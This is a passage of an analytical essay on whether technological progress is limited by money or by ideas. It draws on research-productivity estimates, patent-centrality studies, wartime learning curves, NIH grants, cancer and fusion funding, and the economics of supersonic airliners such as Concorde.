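The most serious criticism of the chip result is that it depends on how an idea is defined. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as whatever raises performance by a fixed percentage, and by that definition research productivity fell 18-fold. Guzey and colleagues show that if an idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, the same history gives a 64,197-fold rise in research productivity. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is a convenience and that a more accurate title for their paper might have been "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?"

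Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on the research, makes a related complaint. It counts 25 doublings of chip density since the early 1970s, which had made chips about 32 million times as dense. According to the comment, it is unsurprising that going from 32 million to 64 million takes more researchers than going from one to two.

These objections are fair to the title of the paper but do less damage to the model. Multiplying both sides of its equation by A gives the number of transistors added each year:

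transistors added per year = a × S × A^(1 − b)

With b at 0.21, the number each researcher adds rises about 64,000-fold as A rises 1.16 million-fold. The two seemingly contradictory results come from the same equation, expressed in different units. In either unit, the model implies that growth would have fallen to about 9 percent a year if research effort had stayed constant, which is the useful number for a forecaster.

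The choice of units matters much more in medicine. Bloom and colleagues measured medical progress in years of life, counting each year gained equally, on the grounds that life expectancy normally rises in a straight line. Guzey and colleagues reply that American life expectancy did not rise that way, since it grew by 0.38 years per year between 1900 and 1949 but by only 0.18 between 1950 and 2010. They also argue that each extra year should take more ideas than the last, because the yearly risk of dying climbs steeply with age. If life expectancy rises with the logarithm of the number of ideas, medical research became 1.2 times more productive between 1975 and 2006. Whether medical research got harder therefore depends on an assumption about how ideas affect life expectancy, which can't be tested with the data.

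Crops have the reverse problem, because Bloom and colleagues measured yield growth in percentages, while yields in their data grew by roughly constant amounts. A farmer who gains two bushels an acre every year gains a smaller percentage each time. By the time the yield has doubled, the growth rate has halved, and so has measured research productivity, even if the number of researchers stays the same. This might be a good description of diminishing returns, but it also means that part of the reported decline would have appeared without any increase in research effort.

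Research effort is difficult to measure. In an essay on the chip data, Nintil asks which companies' spending to count, since equipment makers also do research that makes denser chips possible. According to the essay, including Intel has a dominant effect and makes research productivity fall much faster, though the baseline estimate of Bloom and colleagues is around the middle of the alternatives they tried. Nintil also suggests that some companies may have become worse at research. If so, a better-managed rival could have achieved more with the same technical opportunities, and the industry's falling productivity would overstate how hard the problem had become.

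Extra researchers may also duplicate each other's work. Suppose, for illustration, that quadrupling the number of researchers only doubles the amount of useful work. An 18-fold rise in effort then increases useful work about fourfold, and b drops from about 0.2 to 0.1. With constant effort, growth after 43 years would have been about 14 percent a year instead of 9. Rising difficulty would still have slowed the industry, but by less than the simple model implies.

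A single measure of performance misses other kinds of improvement too. Engineers who reduce a chip's power consumption may add no transistors to it, and plant breeders who protect wheat from a new disease may only keep yields from falling, but their salaries still count as research effort. If a field gradually turns to such goals, its measured research productivity falls even though improvements have not become harder to find. This change of priorities would look the same in the data as a shrinking supply of ideas.

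### Why rates differ between technologies

Agreement on how quickly each field gets harder would not explain why some fields improve much faster than others. Researchers have measured improvement over time for only about 30 technologies, which account for less than 15 percent of American patents. In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) used patents to estimate rates for the rest.

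The researchers began by sorting 5.1 million patents, granted between 1976 and 2015, into technologies. The American patent office had used two classification systems, its own and an international one, and the researchers treated each overlap between a class in one and a class in the other as a possible technology. One overlap, between two classes for combustion engines, held more than 20,000 patents. Another, between image projectors and electrical switchboards, was discarded because it held only two, fewer than the roughly nine expected by chance. After discarding overlaps like this one, they had 1,757 technologies with at least 100 patents each.

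Next they calculated how central each patent is in the network of citations. A central patent lies on many of the paths that connect earlier inventions to later ones. In previous work on the 30 measured technologies, Triulzi and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.8 between the centrality of the patents a technology draws on and the logarithm of its improvement rate. Singh and colleagues fitted a similar formula using the centrality of a technology's own patents. Before a statistical correction, it is

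improvement rate = e^(6.22 × centrality − 4.97)

Centrality runs from 0 to 1. A technology with an average centrality of 0.5 would improve by about 15 percent a year, and one with 0.6 by about 29 percent.

Estimated rates of improvement range from 1.9 percent a year, for mechanical devices that remove hair and wrinkles, to 228.8 percent, for software that manages networks of servers. The number of patents in a technology was only weakly related to its rate. Centrality likely matters because a well-connected technology can use advances made elsewhere. If so, a technology's rate of improvement depends heavily on its place among other technologies, which no single funder chose.

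The fastest rates deserve scepticism because they are mostly for software, where there is little long-run performance data to check them against. Growth of 228.8 percent a year, compounded continuously, would multiply performance about nine billion times in a decade. The broad finding that rates differ enormously is safer because it also holds for measured technologies. In Smil's figures, steam turbogenerators improved by 1.5 percent a year and chips by about 35 percent. A field's centrality in patent citations may also partly reflect earlier priorities, because a field that attracts money attracts inventors, who cite each other.

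Singh and colleagues also claim that a technology improves at a roughly constant percentage rate for as long as people have measured it, and that apparent S-curves are short stretches of a noisy exponential. Both claims conflict with AI Impacts' finding that some series spent half their time or more on plateaus.

The two groups disagree partly because they measured different things. Singh and colleagues use performance relative to quantities such as weight, volume or cost. Many of the series in the AI Impacts survey are absolute records, such as the tallest mast or the fastest car, which change only when somebody tries to break them. Steel can become cheaper and stronger every year while the record for the tallest tower stays the same because nobody has ordered a taller one.

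Random variation accounts for some of the rest. If a technology improves by 2 percent a year on average, with random yearly variations of about 10 percentage points, the chance that it will be no better after 20 years is almost one in five. For a technology that improves by 35 percent a year with the same variation, the chance is practically zero. Some long plateaus in slow fields may therefore need no special explanation.

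The other claim is that long-run rates of improvement are independent of effort. Magee and colleagues found in 2016 that technologies kept improving exponentially even where the number of patents per year was not rising exponentially. This is hard to reconcile with the chip estimate, in which constant effort would have reduced growth from 35 percent to 20 percent within 11 years. Patent counts tend to follow research spending, but companies can spend more on each patent, so effort may rise even when the count is steady. A field can also benefit from research that another industry pays for, as camera makers do when chips improve. The field's rate would then look independent of effort because the relevant research was done in another industry.

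### Designs with interlocking parts

The structure of a design may also explain slow progress. In *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2009), McNerney, Farmer and colleagues model a technology as a set of parts or production steps, each with its own cost. Replacing a forklift with a conveyor belt to move a box across a room, for example, would also affect what workers do before and after that step. In the model, changing any part alters the costs of d parts, including that one.

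Invention in the model is trial and error. An inventor picks a part at random and tries a change, which gives new random costs to that part and to all the parts it affects. The inventor keeps the change only if their total cost falls.

The simplest case is a technology with a single part, whose cost starts somewhere between 0 and 1. If new costs are equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, the chance of an improvement equals the current cost. When the cost is 0.5, half of all attempts succeed, but when it is 0.01, only one in a hundred does. After t attempts the average cost is

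c = 1 ÷ (1 + t)

Each success still reduces the cost by half on average, but successes become rarer and rarer.

Interlocking parts make this much worse because a change has to work for the whole group. Cutting the cost of a single independent part to a tenth makes the next success ten times rarer. If each part affects three parts, the same reduction makes success a thousand times rarer. In the long run, cost falls in proportion to

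t^(−1/(γd))

where γ measures how hard it is to find a better version of a single part. If γd is 1, doubling the number of attempts halves the cost. If γd is 3, doubling the attempts cuts the cost by only about 20 percent. That is close to a typical learning curve, in which unit cost falls by a similar share each time the total number of units ever made doubles. The total number of parts makes no difference to this long-run rate, although a technology with many parts takes longer to get going.

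This result has the same form as the model of research effort. If performance is the inverse of cost, and each researcher makes a fixed number of attempts a year, the equation becomes g = K × S × A^(−γd), with K a constant. The exponent b, which economists estimate from data, would then equal γd and be a property of the design. A b of about 3, as in the whole economy, could mean that γ is 1 and each change affects three parts. The value of 0.2 for chips is harder to interpret. Because a change must affect at least one part, γ would have to be 0.2 or less, which would mean that better versions of each part were unusually easy to find.

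In real designs, some parts have many more connections than others. McNerney and colleagues show that the slowest-improving part eventually accounts for most of the cost and holds back everything else. When there is only one such part, the cost curve looks like a staircase, with long flat stretches and occasional large drops. Inventors work just as hard during the flat stretches as during the drops. The model thus produces plateaus without a physical limit or any loss of interest, and the timing of the next improvement is unpredictable.

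The argument rests on mathematics and simulation, and the inventors in its model search blindly. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) criticises models of this kind for leaving out the exchange between science and technology. Nelson's work on applied science suggests that this omission is large, and that better science might speed up improvement in a complicated technology without making the technology simpler.

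The patent estimates and the design model both support the view that a field's structure largely determines how fast it improves, but people choose part of that structure. Engineers can divide a machine into modules so that changing one part does not affect the others, and McNerney and colleagues suggest using their theory to design technologies that improve faster. A company may still prefer a less modular design if it works better today.

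### When effort and opportunity fall together

In the chip industry, research effort rose as improvement became harder. Economists could estimate both effects because the added effort sped up growth while the added difficulty slowed it. In a stalled field, difficulty and a lack of effort often both slow progress.

Suppose performance in some field was growing by 8 percent a year and now grows by 2 percent, while research spending and the improvement per researcher have both halved. Engineers may have used up the best ideas, leading companies to cut their budgets. In that case, restoring the budgets would raise growth to 4 percent at most, because the easy improvements would still be gone.

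In another history, a government lost interest and cut the budget first. The best researchers left for other fields, a test site closed, and those who stayed achieved less because they had fewer colleagues and worse equipment. The improvement per researcher also halved here, although the technical opportunities were as good as ever. Restoring the budget could bring back the full 8 percent once the field had rebuilt its teams and facilities.

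Both histories produce identical series for performance, spending and research productivity, so more years of the same data would not distinguish them. The order of events is also weak evidence. Companies cut research when they expect poor results, so spending can fall before performance does even when the cause is a shortage of ideas.

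## Wars, funding shocks and changes in demand as natural experiments

To tell whether a field ran short of money or of ideas, researchers need a case in which funding or demand changed for reasons unrelated to the field's prospects. A war, a baby boom or a quirk in the rules for awarding grants can cause such a change, which economists call a natural experiment.

Comparisons of spending and progress are misleading because governments and companies fund promising fields, which would probably advance faster than others even if the extra money achieved nothing. Sales figures have the problem that Mowery and Rosenberg identified, because products sell more when progress makes them cheaper.

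### The trouble with learning curves

In 1936 the American aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that the cost of an aeroplane fell in a regular way as the factory built more of them. His learning curve is

unit cost = c × Z^(−b)

where Z is the number of units made so far, which economists call experience, and c is a constant. If b is 0.32, each doubling of Z reduces the cost by 20 percent. Governments often justify subsidies this way, on the reasoning that early purchases will make a technology cheap enough to sell without help.

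The reasoning fails if the cost would have fallen anyway. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) illustrates this with a model by the economist William Nordhaus. Suppose that experience has no effect on cost, and that a product becomes 5 percent cheaper each year because of advances in other industries. The lower price raises sales by 5 percent a year, and growing demand adds another 5 percent, so output grows by 10 percent a year while cost falls by 5 percent. A learning curve fitted to these figures would give a b of 0.5. Each doubling of experience would then seem to cut the cost by 29 percent, even though a subsidy that increased output would not lower the cost at all.

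The obvious remedy is to add a time trend, which represents improvement that would happen regardless of how many units the factory makes:

unit cost = c × Z^(−b) × e^(−at)

Here t is time and a is the rate at which cost falls without any new experience. But when output grows at a steady rate g, experience soon grows at the same rate, and cost falls each year by

b × g + a

The data show only this sum. If output grows by 20 percent a year and cost falls by 8 percent, b could equally be 0.4 with no time trend or zero with a time trend of 8 percent. Separating the two effects requires a product whose output both rose and fell over time.

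### American production in the Second World War

American factories made about two thirds of the military equipment that the two sides produced in the Second World War. The armed forces bought what they needed at the front with little regard for price. An official review in 1943 noted that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". The War Production Board, which coordinated the effort, had issued contracting criteria in March 1942 that put speed of delivery first and did not mention price.

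Orders also rose and fell with the fighting. Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September and had cut output sharply by the following spring. The labour needed for each car fell throughout. If this improvement had depended on the rate of output, it should have stopped or reversed when production dropped.

Lafond and his co-authors assembled three datasets. The first has 152 monthly series, 23 of them from Ford's archives, on the labour hours needed to build particular aircraft, ships and vehicles. The second has an early-war and a late-war cost for each of 523 products, from fighters to ammunition. Greenwald found those costs in a formerly classified handbook in the National Archives. The third contains price indices for contracts placed by branches of the War Department.

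| Data | Fall in cost per month | Fall in cost per doubling of experience | Share of the fall due to the time trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of labour, 152 series | 6.6% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs, 523 products | 0.8% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices, 7 series in the main estimate | 0.8% | 7% | 54% |

In the labour data, for example, experience grew by about 20 percent a month, and the estimate of b is 0.217. Multiplying the two gives a fall of 4.4 percent a month from experience. The time trend adds 2.2 percent, for a total of 6.6 percent. Averaged over the three sets, experience and the time trend contributed about equally. The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), describes their shares as "roughly similar proportions".

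The estimates depend partly on how much experience factories had before the war, which nobody recorded product by product. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2021), in *Online Appendix for "Can stimulating demand drive costs down?"*, put earlier output of trucks at about twice the wartime total and earlier output of tanks at 1 percent of it. Other plausible guesses change the share attributed to the time trend but do not raise it above about 70 percent.

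The contract data are the weakest of the three. When Lafond and colleagues allowed each branch its own time trend, the effect of experience disappeared, although the margin of error was wide. They also left out the branch that bought clothing and other common goods, because its prices had risen. The labour data have a different problem. Hours of labour per aircraft fall when a factory installs more machinery, even if nobody has learned anything. Peter Thompson, who collected better figures on the yards that built Liberty cargo ships, found that new equipment explained most of an improvement that earlier economists had credited to experience.

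Results also varied widely among the 523 products. Experience and the time trend together explain only about 17 percent of the variation in costs over time, so an official who doubled the order for one weapon could not have counted on the average result. Lafond and colleagues therefore advise governments to check whether a product's cost has fallen with experience before subsidising it.

The time trend includes everything that made all the products cheaper at the same rate, so it doesn't measure the share of progress that no government could influence. During the war, it may have included federal research, which grew very quickly. The study separates the effect of buying more of one product from all other influences, some of which also reflected priorities.

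### Why the B-17 became cheaper to build

Evidence from the same war also counts against Wright's formula. In *Learning by New Experiences*, Mishina studied the Boeing factory in Seattle that built the B-17 bomber. Direct labour per airframe fell from 142,837 hours in September 1941 to 15,316 by August 1944. A simple learning curve fits this decline well and implies that hours fell by 28 percent with each doubling of experience.

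Then the air force wanted fewer B-17s. Boeing cut production, and by December 1944 the hours had risen to 21,357. Experience can only accumulate, so the formula cannot explain an increase. Mishina tried another measure, the factory's highest monthly output to date. Once he included it, along with the current output rate and capital per worker, total experience no longer had a detectable effect.

His history of the factory helps to explain why. Boeing had most of its buildings and tools in place by the middle of 1942, for a planned output of 75 aircraft a month. It later reached 362 a month in the same space. Managers sped up production by dividing the work into more sections, reducing the number of badly fitting parts that assemblers had to rework, and tracking deliveries more closely. The average time an aircraft spent in production fell from 1.48 months in late 1942 to 0.48 months in 1944.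 The workers had not become more experienced, since many skilled men had enlisted or become supervisors, and thousands of women with no factory background replaced them.

Mishina's statistical result depends largely on the last nine months of his data, because until the peak in March 1944 the factory's output and its highest output so far were almost the same. During those nine months Boeing was also converting the factory to the larger B-29, which could have raised the hours by itself. Lafond and colleagues report that his finding does not hold across their wider data, and Ford's armoured car is a clear counterexample. But his account of how the factory improved doesn't depend on the regression, and it suggests that Boeing learned more by attempting a rate of production it had never managed before than by repeating the same work.

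Ilzetzki (2023), in *Learning by Necessity*, found something similar in a much larger sample of 61 aircraft plants. He first points out a flaw in treating all wartime orders as a natural experiment. The war determined how many aircraft the country needed, but officials chose which plants built them and favoured those they expected to deliver. In his data, the plants that had built the most were already more productive up to a year earlier.

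To avoid this, Ilzetzki used changes in military strategy. For example, after the air force lost 60 of 376 bombers in a raid on Schweinfurt in August 1943, commanders became convinced that bombers needed fighter escorts. A decision to buy more fighters had nothing to do with how well any one fighter plant was run. He therefore predicted each production line's orders from the national output of the same broad type of aircraft at all the other plants.

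An extra 1 percent of demand raised productivity by about a third of a percent. Productivity here means output per combined unit of labour and capital, adjusted for how intensively the plant used its capital, so longer shifts cannot explain the result. The effect was 60 to 100 percent larger in plants that were already working close to capacity. These plants could not meet new orders by using idle machines and workers, so they had to find better ways of working. They contracted out more of their work and kept absenteeism from rising as much as it did in other plants. They also appear to have adopted production-line methods sooner.

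In 1940 President Roosevelt called for 50,000 aircraft, a target that some leading economists thought beyond the country's capacity. The industry built about twice that number in 1944 alone, so demand can push production past what experts think possible. Ilzetzki's results also suggest that large, urgent orders force changes in method that small, steady ones do not. Both findings apply to making more of an existing design, though. The B-17's cruising speed and altitude did not change after 1941, while the labour needed to build one fell by almost 90 percent.

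### Research grants and drug markets

The effect of money on invention is harder to isolate, because funders choose the most promising research. In a 2019 paper, Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat found an element of luck in the procedures of the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of medical research in the United States. Most of its institutes specialise in a group of diseases, but panels organised by scientific subject judge the proposals. The agency ranks each proposal against others from the same panel, and each institute then funds its proposals in rank order until its money runs out. A proposal may therefore go unfunded because it faced unusually strong rivals in its panel, while one of similar quality from another panel gets funding.

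Azoulay and his co-authors compared areas of research that had similar proposals near the funding cut-off but received different amounts of money. An additional $10 million led to 2.7 more patents by drug and biotechnology companies, or about one patent for every two grants. Many of these patents concerned diseases other than the one the grant was for, so counting only patents for the target disease would have understated the benefit. The estimate applies to proposals that only just succeeded or failed, which makes it a good guide to the effect of a modest change in the budget but not of tripling it. It also measures patents, which need much more work before they lead to treatments.

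Markets affect medical invention too. In a 2004 paper, Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Linn used the ageing of the American baby boom as a natural experiment. As this large generation reached middle age, the market grew for drugs taken by middle-aged people and shrank for those taken by the young. Drug companies could foresee this change but had not caused it. Acemoglu and Linn estimated that a 1 percent increase in market size leads to about 4 percent more new drugs, not counting generic copies.

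In 2015 Pierre Dubois and three co-authors used newer methods and sales data from several countries, and estimated that a 1 percent larger market brings 0.23 percent more new drugs. At that rate, doubling a market would bring 17 percent more new drugs. The earlier estimate, if it held for so large a change, would mean sixteen times as many as before, which is hard to believe. Dubois and his co-authors calculate that each new drug requires about $2.5 billion of additional revenue. This is plausible given what companies spend on developing, making and distributing a drug, and is a good reason to prefer the lower estimate. Both papers find that demand influences what companies invent, as Schmookler thought, but on the lower estimate a very large change in demand has only a modest effect.

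One reason may be that scientists are reluctant to change subjects. Kyle Myers studied this in 2020, using cases in which the National Institutes of Health set money aside for a particular topic and invited scientists to apply. He measured how close each topic was to a scientist's earlier work and how the money on offer affected the decision to apply. He found that it took a lot of money to get scientists to change direction even slightly. But those who applied for these targeted grants were productive enough that the extra expense may have been worthwhile. A restored budget may therefore take years to have its full effect on a stalled field, because many of the people who could do the work have built careers in something else.

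Once researchers do move, the effects can last for decades. During the Second World War the Office of Scientific Research and Development, a US government agency, placed more than 2,000 research contracts with companies and universities, including for work on radar and penicillin. Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat reported in 2023 that places which received more of this research went on to patent more, and that the difference lasted until at least the 1970s. American invention also shifted towards the fields that the agency had funded. The war explains why the government suddenly spent so much, but it doesn't fully explain where the money went, because the agency looked for projects that could help to win the war quickly, and these were likely to be promising ones. The result is therefore stronger evidence that a temporary programme can have lasting effects than of how large those effects would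 be in a field chosen at random.

### Cancer after 1971

President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in December 1971. The National Cancer Institute's budget grew from about $230 million that year to about $1 billion in 1980, roughly doubling after inflation. Some members of Congress had called for a cure by the country's bicentennial in 1976.

The American death rate from cancer, adjusted for age, kept rising until 1991 and has since fallen by about a third. Much of that fall came from people giving up smoking, so results for particular cancers are a better measure of what the research achieved than the overall rate. Doctors began curing most men with advanced testicular cancer in the late 1970s, after adding the drug cisplatin to their treatments. In the early 1960s the most common childhood leukaemia killed most of the children who had it, whereas today about 90 percent are alive five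 years after diagnosis. The five-year survival rate for pancreatic cancer is still only about 13 percent.

As with the cancers that Nelson compared, market size does not explain these differences, since pancreatic cancer is far more common than testicular cancer. Doctors had been improving their treatments for childhood leukaemia since the 1950s, so the successes were not simply a result of the Act. Extra money helped much more where researchers already had a partly effective drug or method.

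In other cases the benefit came late and from an unexpected source. In the 1970s the National Cancer Institute spent heavily on looking for viruses that cause cancer in people and found few. But Michael Bishop and Harold Varmus, who were studying a virus that causes tumours in chickens, showed in 1976 that its cancer gene had come from a normal cell. Biologists went on to find many human genes that can cause cancer when they are damaged. Drugs that act on the products of such genes did not reach patients until around the turn of the century, so an assessment in 1985 could reasonably have concluded that the spending had failed. One would expect a long delay followed by a jump when knowledge was missing.

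### Fusion and the budgets that never came

Fusion research lacks even this kind of test. A fusion reactor would produce energy by joining the nuclei of light atoms, usually two heavy forms of hydrogen. To do this, it must hold an extremely hot gas together for long enough, which most designs do with magnets. In 1976 the American energy research agency published a plan with five possible budgets for building a demonstration power plant. The largest was expected to produce a plant in about 1990, and three smaller ones in 1993, 1998 and 2005. The smallest, which kept spending roughly constant, was never expected to produce one.

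Congress granted none of the four larger budgets for long enough to test the date attached to it. In 1980 it passed a law calling for a demonstration plant by the end of the century, but it did not provide the money. Spending on magnetic fusion peaked at more than $450 million in 1984 and fell to about $230 million by 1997, without adjusting for inflation. In 1986 the government finished a $372 million fusion machine at Livermore in California and closed it without running any experiments.

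The budget history shows that the United States government withheld money from fusion, but not that the money would have produced a power plant. Supporters of fusion often cite the plan as proof that the country chose not to have fusion power, but the plan's dates came from officials who ran the programme and would have spent the money. Those officials also could not know what they would need to discover. In 1982 physicists in Germany came across a way of running a tokamak, the leading type of magnetic machine, that roughly doubled how long it held its heat. Later designs depend on it. A country aiming for a power plant in 1990 would have had to choose much of its design before that discovery, or hope that a larger programme would make the discovery sooner.

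Other countries provide limited evidence, because none carried out a programme on the scale of the larger American budgets either. Europe's JET tokamak in England produced 16 megawatts of fusion power in 1997 from 24 megawatts of heating, a ratio of 0.67. No tokamak had beaten that ratio by the time JET closed in 2023. Its intended successor is ITER, a far larger machine under construction in France. Seven partners, including the European Union, the United States and China, agreed to build it in 2006 and expected to switch it on in about 2016. Under the schedule published in 2024, research will start in 2034 and the machine will begin using full-power fuel in 2039. ITER has received many billions of euros, so lack of money cannot fully explain its delays. They are partly political, because the partners divided the manufacture of its components among themselves.

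The best fusion results have come from the National Ignition Facility in California, which the United States built mainly to study nuclear weapons without exploding them. Its lasers compress a small pellet of fuel. In December 2022 they delivered 2.05 megajoules to a target, which released 3.15 megajoules, and in 2025 a shot released 8.6 megajoules. It is therefore physically possible for a target to release more energy than it receives. But the lasers draw about 300 megajoules of electricity for each shot, so the facility is nowhere near being a power station.

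Fusion has recently begun to receive larger sums. The Fusion Industry Association, a trade body, counted almost $10 billion of investment in private fusion companies by the middle of 2025. The head of the American government's fusion office said in 2024 that China was spending about $1.5 billion a year, nearly twice the American budget. No fusion plant yet supplies electricity to a grid. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, the best-funded private company, plans to start up a tokamak in 2027 that should produce more power than its heating systems supply. Its magnets use a type of superconductor that was unknown in 1976. If the company succeeds, believers in the 1976 plan and sceptics will still disagree about whether the obstacle had been a lack of money or a lack of such magnets.

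### Why a response to money doesn't rule out a ceiling

The wartime and medical studies estimate how much more progress a field makes when it receives somewhat more money or demand. Most of the estimates are positive, which is enough to reject the view that technologies advance at a fixed rate whatever people decide. But a field that responds well to more money can still eventually reach a limit on what is possible.

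Even a perfect natural experiment cannot show whether a product's cost has a floor if it takes place too early on the learning curve. Suppose that one product becomes 20 percent cheaper with every doubling of experience, without limit. A second product can never cost less than a tenth of its original price, because of the materials in it, and the other nine tenths of its cost fall by 22 percent with every doubling. After three doublings the first product costs 51 percent of its original price and the second 53 percent, a difference too small to detect in any real factory's records. After twenty doublings the first costs about 1 percent and the second 11 percent.

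A study of one measure of progress also can't show the limit on another. Wartime orders gave Boeing a strong reason to build B-17s faster. The records of its Seattle factory show how well it responded, but not how fast a bomber could be made to fly, because Boeing had settled the basic design in 1941 and spent the rest of the war building more B-17s.

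## Aircraft speed since the 1960s

The B-17, a bomber used in the Second World War, cruised at about 180 miles per hour. In 1965, an American jet flew more than eleven times as fast. Official speed records for aeroplanes that take off under their own power rose in large steps and then stopped rising.

| Year | Aircraft | Record (miles per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| 1939 | Messerschmitt Me 209, with a propeller | 469 |
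| 1945 | Gloster Meteor, a jet | 606 |
| 1956 | Fairey Delta 2 | 1,132 |
| 1965 | Lockheed YF-12A | 2,070 |
| 1976 | Lockheed SR-71 | 2,193 |

The speed record for jet aircraft more than tripled between 1945 and 1965, rose by 6 percent over the next eleven years, and has not changed in the fifty years since. Rocket planes went faster. In October 1967 an American X-15 reached 4,520 miles per hour, but it was dropped from a bomber in flight and used up its fuel in about two minutes.

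Airliner speeds stopped rising earlier and at a much lower level. The Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, cruised at a little over Mach 0.8. (Mach 1 is the speed of sound, about 660 miles per hour at cruising height.) The 747 of 1970 cruised at Mach 0.85, and so does the 787 of 2011. The main exception was Concorde, the Anglo-French airliner that carried passengers at Mach 2 from 1976 to 2003.

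The military and civil stalls need separate explanations, and the military one is easier to find. Air forces kept large budgets after 1976, and no law stopped them from flying faster, but speed had become less useful to them. In 1960 a Soviet missile brought down an American U-2 spy plane at about 70,000 feet, and satellites were soon photographing the same targets without risking a pilot. The US Air Force first retired the SR-71 in 1990, largely because it cost so much to run, and spent heavily on aircraft that are hard to detect by radar. The F-35 fighter's top speed is about Mach 1.6, lower than that of many 1960s fighters. The military stall therefore looks mostly like a change of priorities.

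### Drag, heat and noise

An aircraft sends out pressure waves that travel at the speed of sound. When the aircraft flies well below that speed, the waves travel ahead of it and the air begins to move aside before it arrives. At about Mach 0.85, air speeding up over the curved top of the wing is already supersonic in places, and it slows down through a shock wave, a thin layer in which the pressure jumps. Making shock waves takes energy, which the aircraft supplies by overcoming extra drag, called wave drag. Wave drag rises steeply as the aircraft approaches Mach 1, so airliners cruise just below the speed where the rise begins. A thin wing and a narrow body reduce wave drag, but a narrow body holds fewer seats and a thin wing works poorly at landing speed.

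Fast aircraft also get hot because they compress the air in front of them. The temperature at the nose is approximately

nose temperature = air temperature × (1 + 0.2 × M²)

where M is the Mach number and both temperatures are in kelvin. At cruising height the air is at about −56 °C. The nose of a 747 therefore stays at about −25 °C, while Concorde's reached about 120 °C and the SR-71's, at Mach 3.2, nearly 390 °C. Concorde's designers chose Mach 2 because ordinary aluminium alloys weaken at temperatures much above this. Flying faster meant building in titanium, as Lockheed did for the SR-71, and titanium was expensive and hard to work.

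The third problem is the sonic boom. As shock waves from different parts of a supersonic aircraft travel down, they merge into two sharp compressions, one from the nose and one from the tail, which people on the ground hear as a crack like thunder. The boom follows the aircraft along its whole route. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, had military jets make 1,253 booms over Oklahoma City in about six months. By the end, about a quarter of the residents interviewed said they could not learn to live with them.

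All three make speed expensive, but none sets an absolute limit, since the SR-71 overcame the drag and the heat. An equation named after the French aircraft builder Louis Breguet shows how much expense they add.

### Fuel per seat

The distance an aircraft can cruise is

R = (V/c) · (L/D) · ln(W0/W1)

R is the range and V the speed. The engine's fuel consumption, c, is the weight of fuel it burns per hour for each unit of thrust. L/D is the aircraft's lift divided by its drag, and ln is the natural logarithm. W0 is the aircraft's weight at the start of the cruise and W1 its weight at the end, so the difference is the weight of the fuel burned.

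In level flight, lift equals weight and thrust equals drag, so the thrust required is the weight divided by the lift-to-drag ratio (L/D). A higher L/D therefore means the aircraft burns less fuel per hour. The range equation contains a logarithm because the aircraft gets lighter as it burns fuel, so the last tonne of fuel takes it further than the first.

The table applies the equation to a flight of 3,450 miles, the distance from London to New York. The figures for speed, engines and L/D are rounded from commonly published values. The weights are rough estimates for a Concorde with 100 seats and an early 747 with 400.

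| | Concorde | Boeing 747 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, V | 1,330 mph | 560 mph |
| Fuel consumption, c (per hour) | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Lift-to-drag ratio, L/D | 7.1 | 17 |
| (V/c) · (L/D) | 7,900 miles | 15,900 miles |
| W0/W1 needed for the flight | 1.55 | 1.24 |
| Weight per seat at the end | 1.05 tonnes | 0.55 tonnes |
| Fuel burned per seat | 580 kg | 130 kg |

Concorde needed more than four times as much fuel per seat as the 747. Both aircraft burned more on real flights than the equation gives, because it leaves out take-off and climb. The gap between them came from Concorde's higher drag and the greater weight of aircraft needed to carry each passenger. Raising Concorde's lift-to-drag ratio (L/D) from 7.1 to 10, a very large improvement, would still have left it burning nearly three times as much fuel per seat as the 747. Its engines did not add to the gap. They burned twice as much fuel per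 hour for each unit of thrust, but Concorde flew more than twice as far in that hour, so its V/c was slightly better than the 747's.

Passengers would have gained less from each further increase in speed. Doubling the speed of a seven-hour flight saves three and a half hours, but doubling it again saves only an hour and three quarters, and neither shortens the journey to the airport.

The extra 450 kilograms of fuel per seat, about 150 US gallons, cost $18 at early 1973 prices of roughly 12 cents a gallon. By 1981 jet fuel cost about a dollar a gallon and the same amount cost $150, although prices in general had only about doubled. The case against supersonic airliners was therefore weaker when Congress and the airlines were making their decisions than it appeared a decade later.

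### The American airliner and Concorde

Britain and France agreed to build Concorde in 1962. A year later President Kennedy committed the United States to a larger and faster rival, the Supersonic Transport (SST), and Boeing won the contract in 1966. According to Popular Science's *Supersonic jets want a comeback. But can Americans stand the boom?*, the SST was the most expensive project in American commercial aviation up to then. William Shurcliff, a Harvard physicist, founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967 to stop it. He had read the work of the Swedish scientist Bo Lundberg, who warned that sonic booms could affect hundreds of millions of people a day.

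Congress ended funding for Boeing's supersonic airliner in March 1971. The Senate vote was 51 to 46, so a slightly different Senate might have kept the programme going. Opponents objected to the expense and the noise. The government had been paying most of the development cost, and Boeing did not continue with its own money, which suggests that the company did not expect sales to repay the investment.

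In 1973 the FAA prohibited civil aircraft from exceeding Mach 1 over the United States without special permission. According to *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the FAA's proposal to repeal the ban, researchers could not identify a level of sonic boom that people would accept, so the agency restricted speed instead of noise. It said at the time that it had no objection to speed as such, and that supersonic flight without a boom on the ground might one day be possible.

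In January 1973, shortly before the FAA's ban on supersonic flight over land became final, Pan American and TWA gave up their options to buy Concorde, and most other airlines soon did the same. Oil prices did not rise sharply until October. The airlines could anticipate the ban because the FAA had proposed it in 1970. But Pan American gave up its options even though it had no domestic network and mainly flew across oceans, where the ban did not apply.

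Only the state airlines of Britain and France had their own Concorde fleets, and their governments wrote off the development cost, which had grown from an estimated £150 million or so in 1962 to more than £1 billion. *Concorde-Erbe*, an article in the Swiss newspaper Blick, notes that Concorde could not fly at full speed over the American mainland or much of Europe. This left few routes besides those from London and Paris to New York, and production ended in 1979 after 16 aircraft, not counting prototypes and test aircraft.

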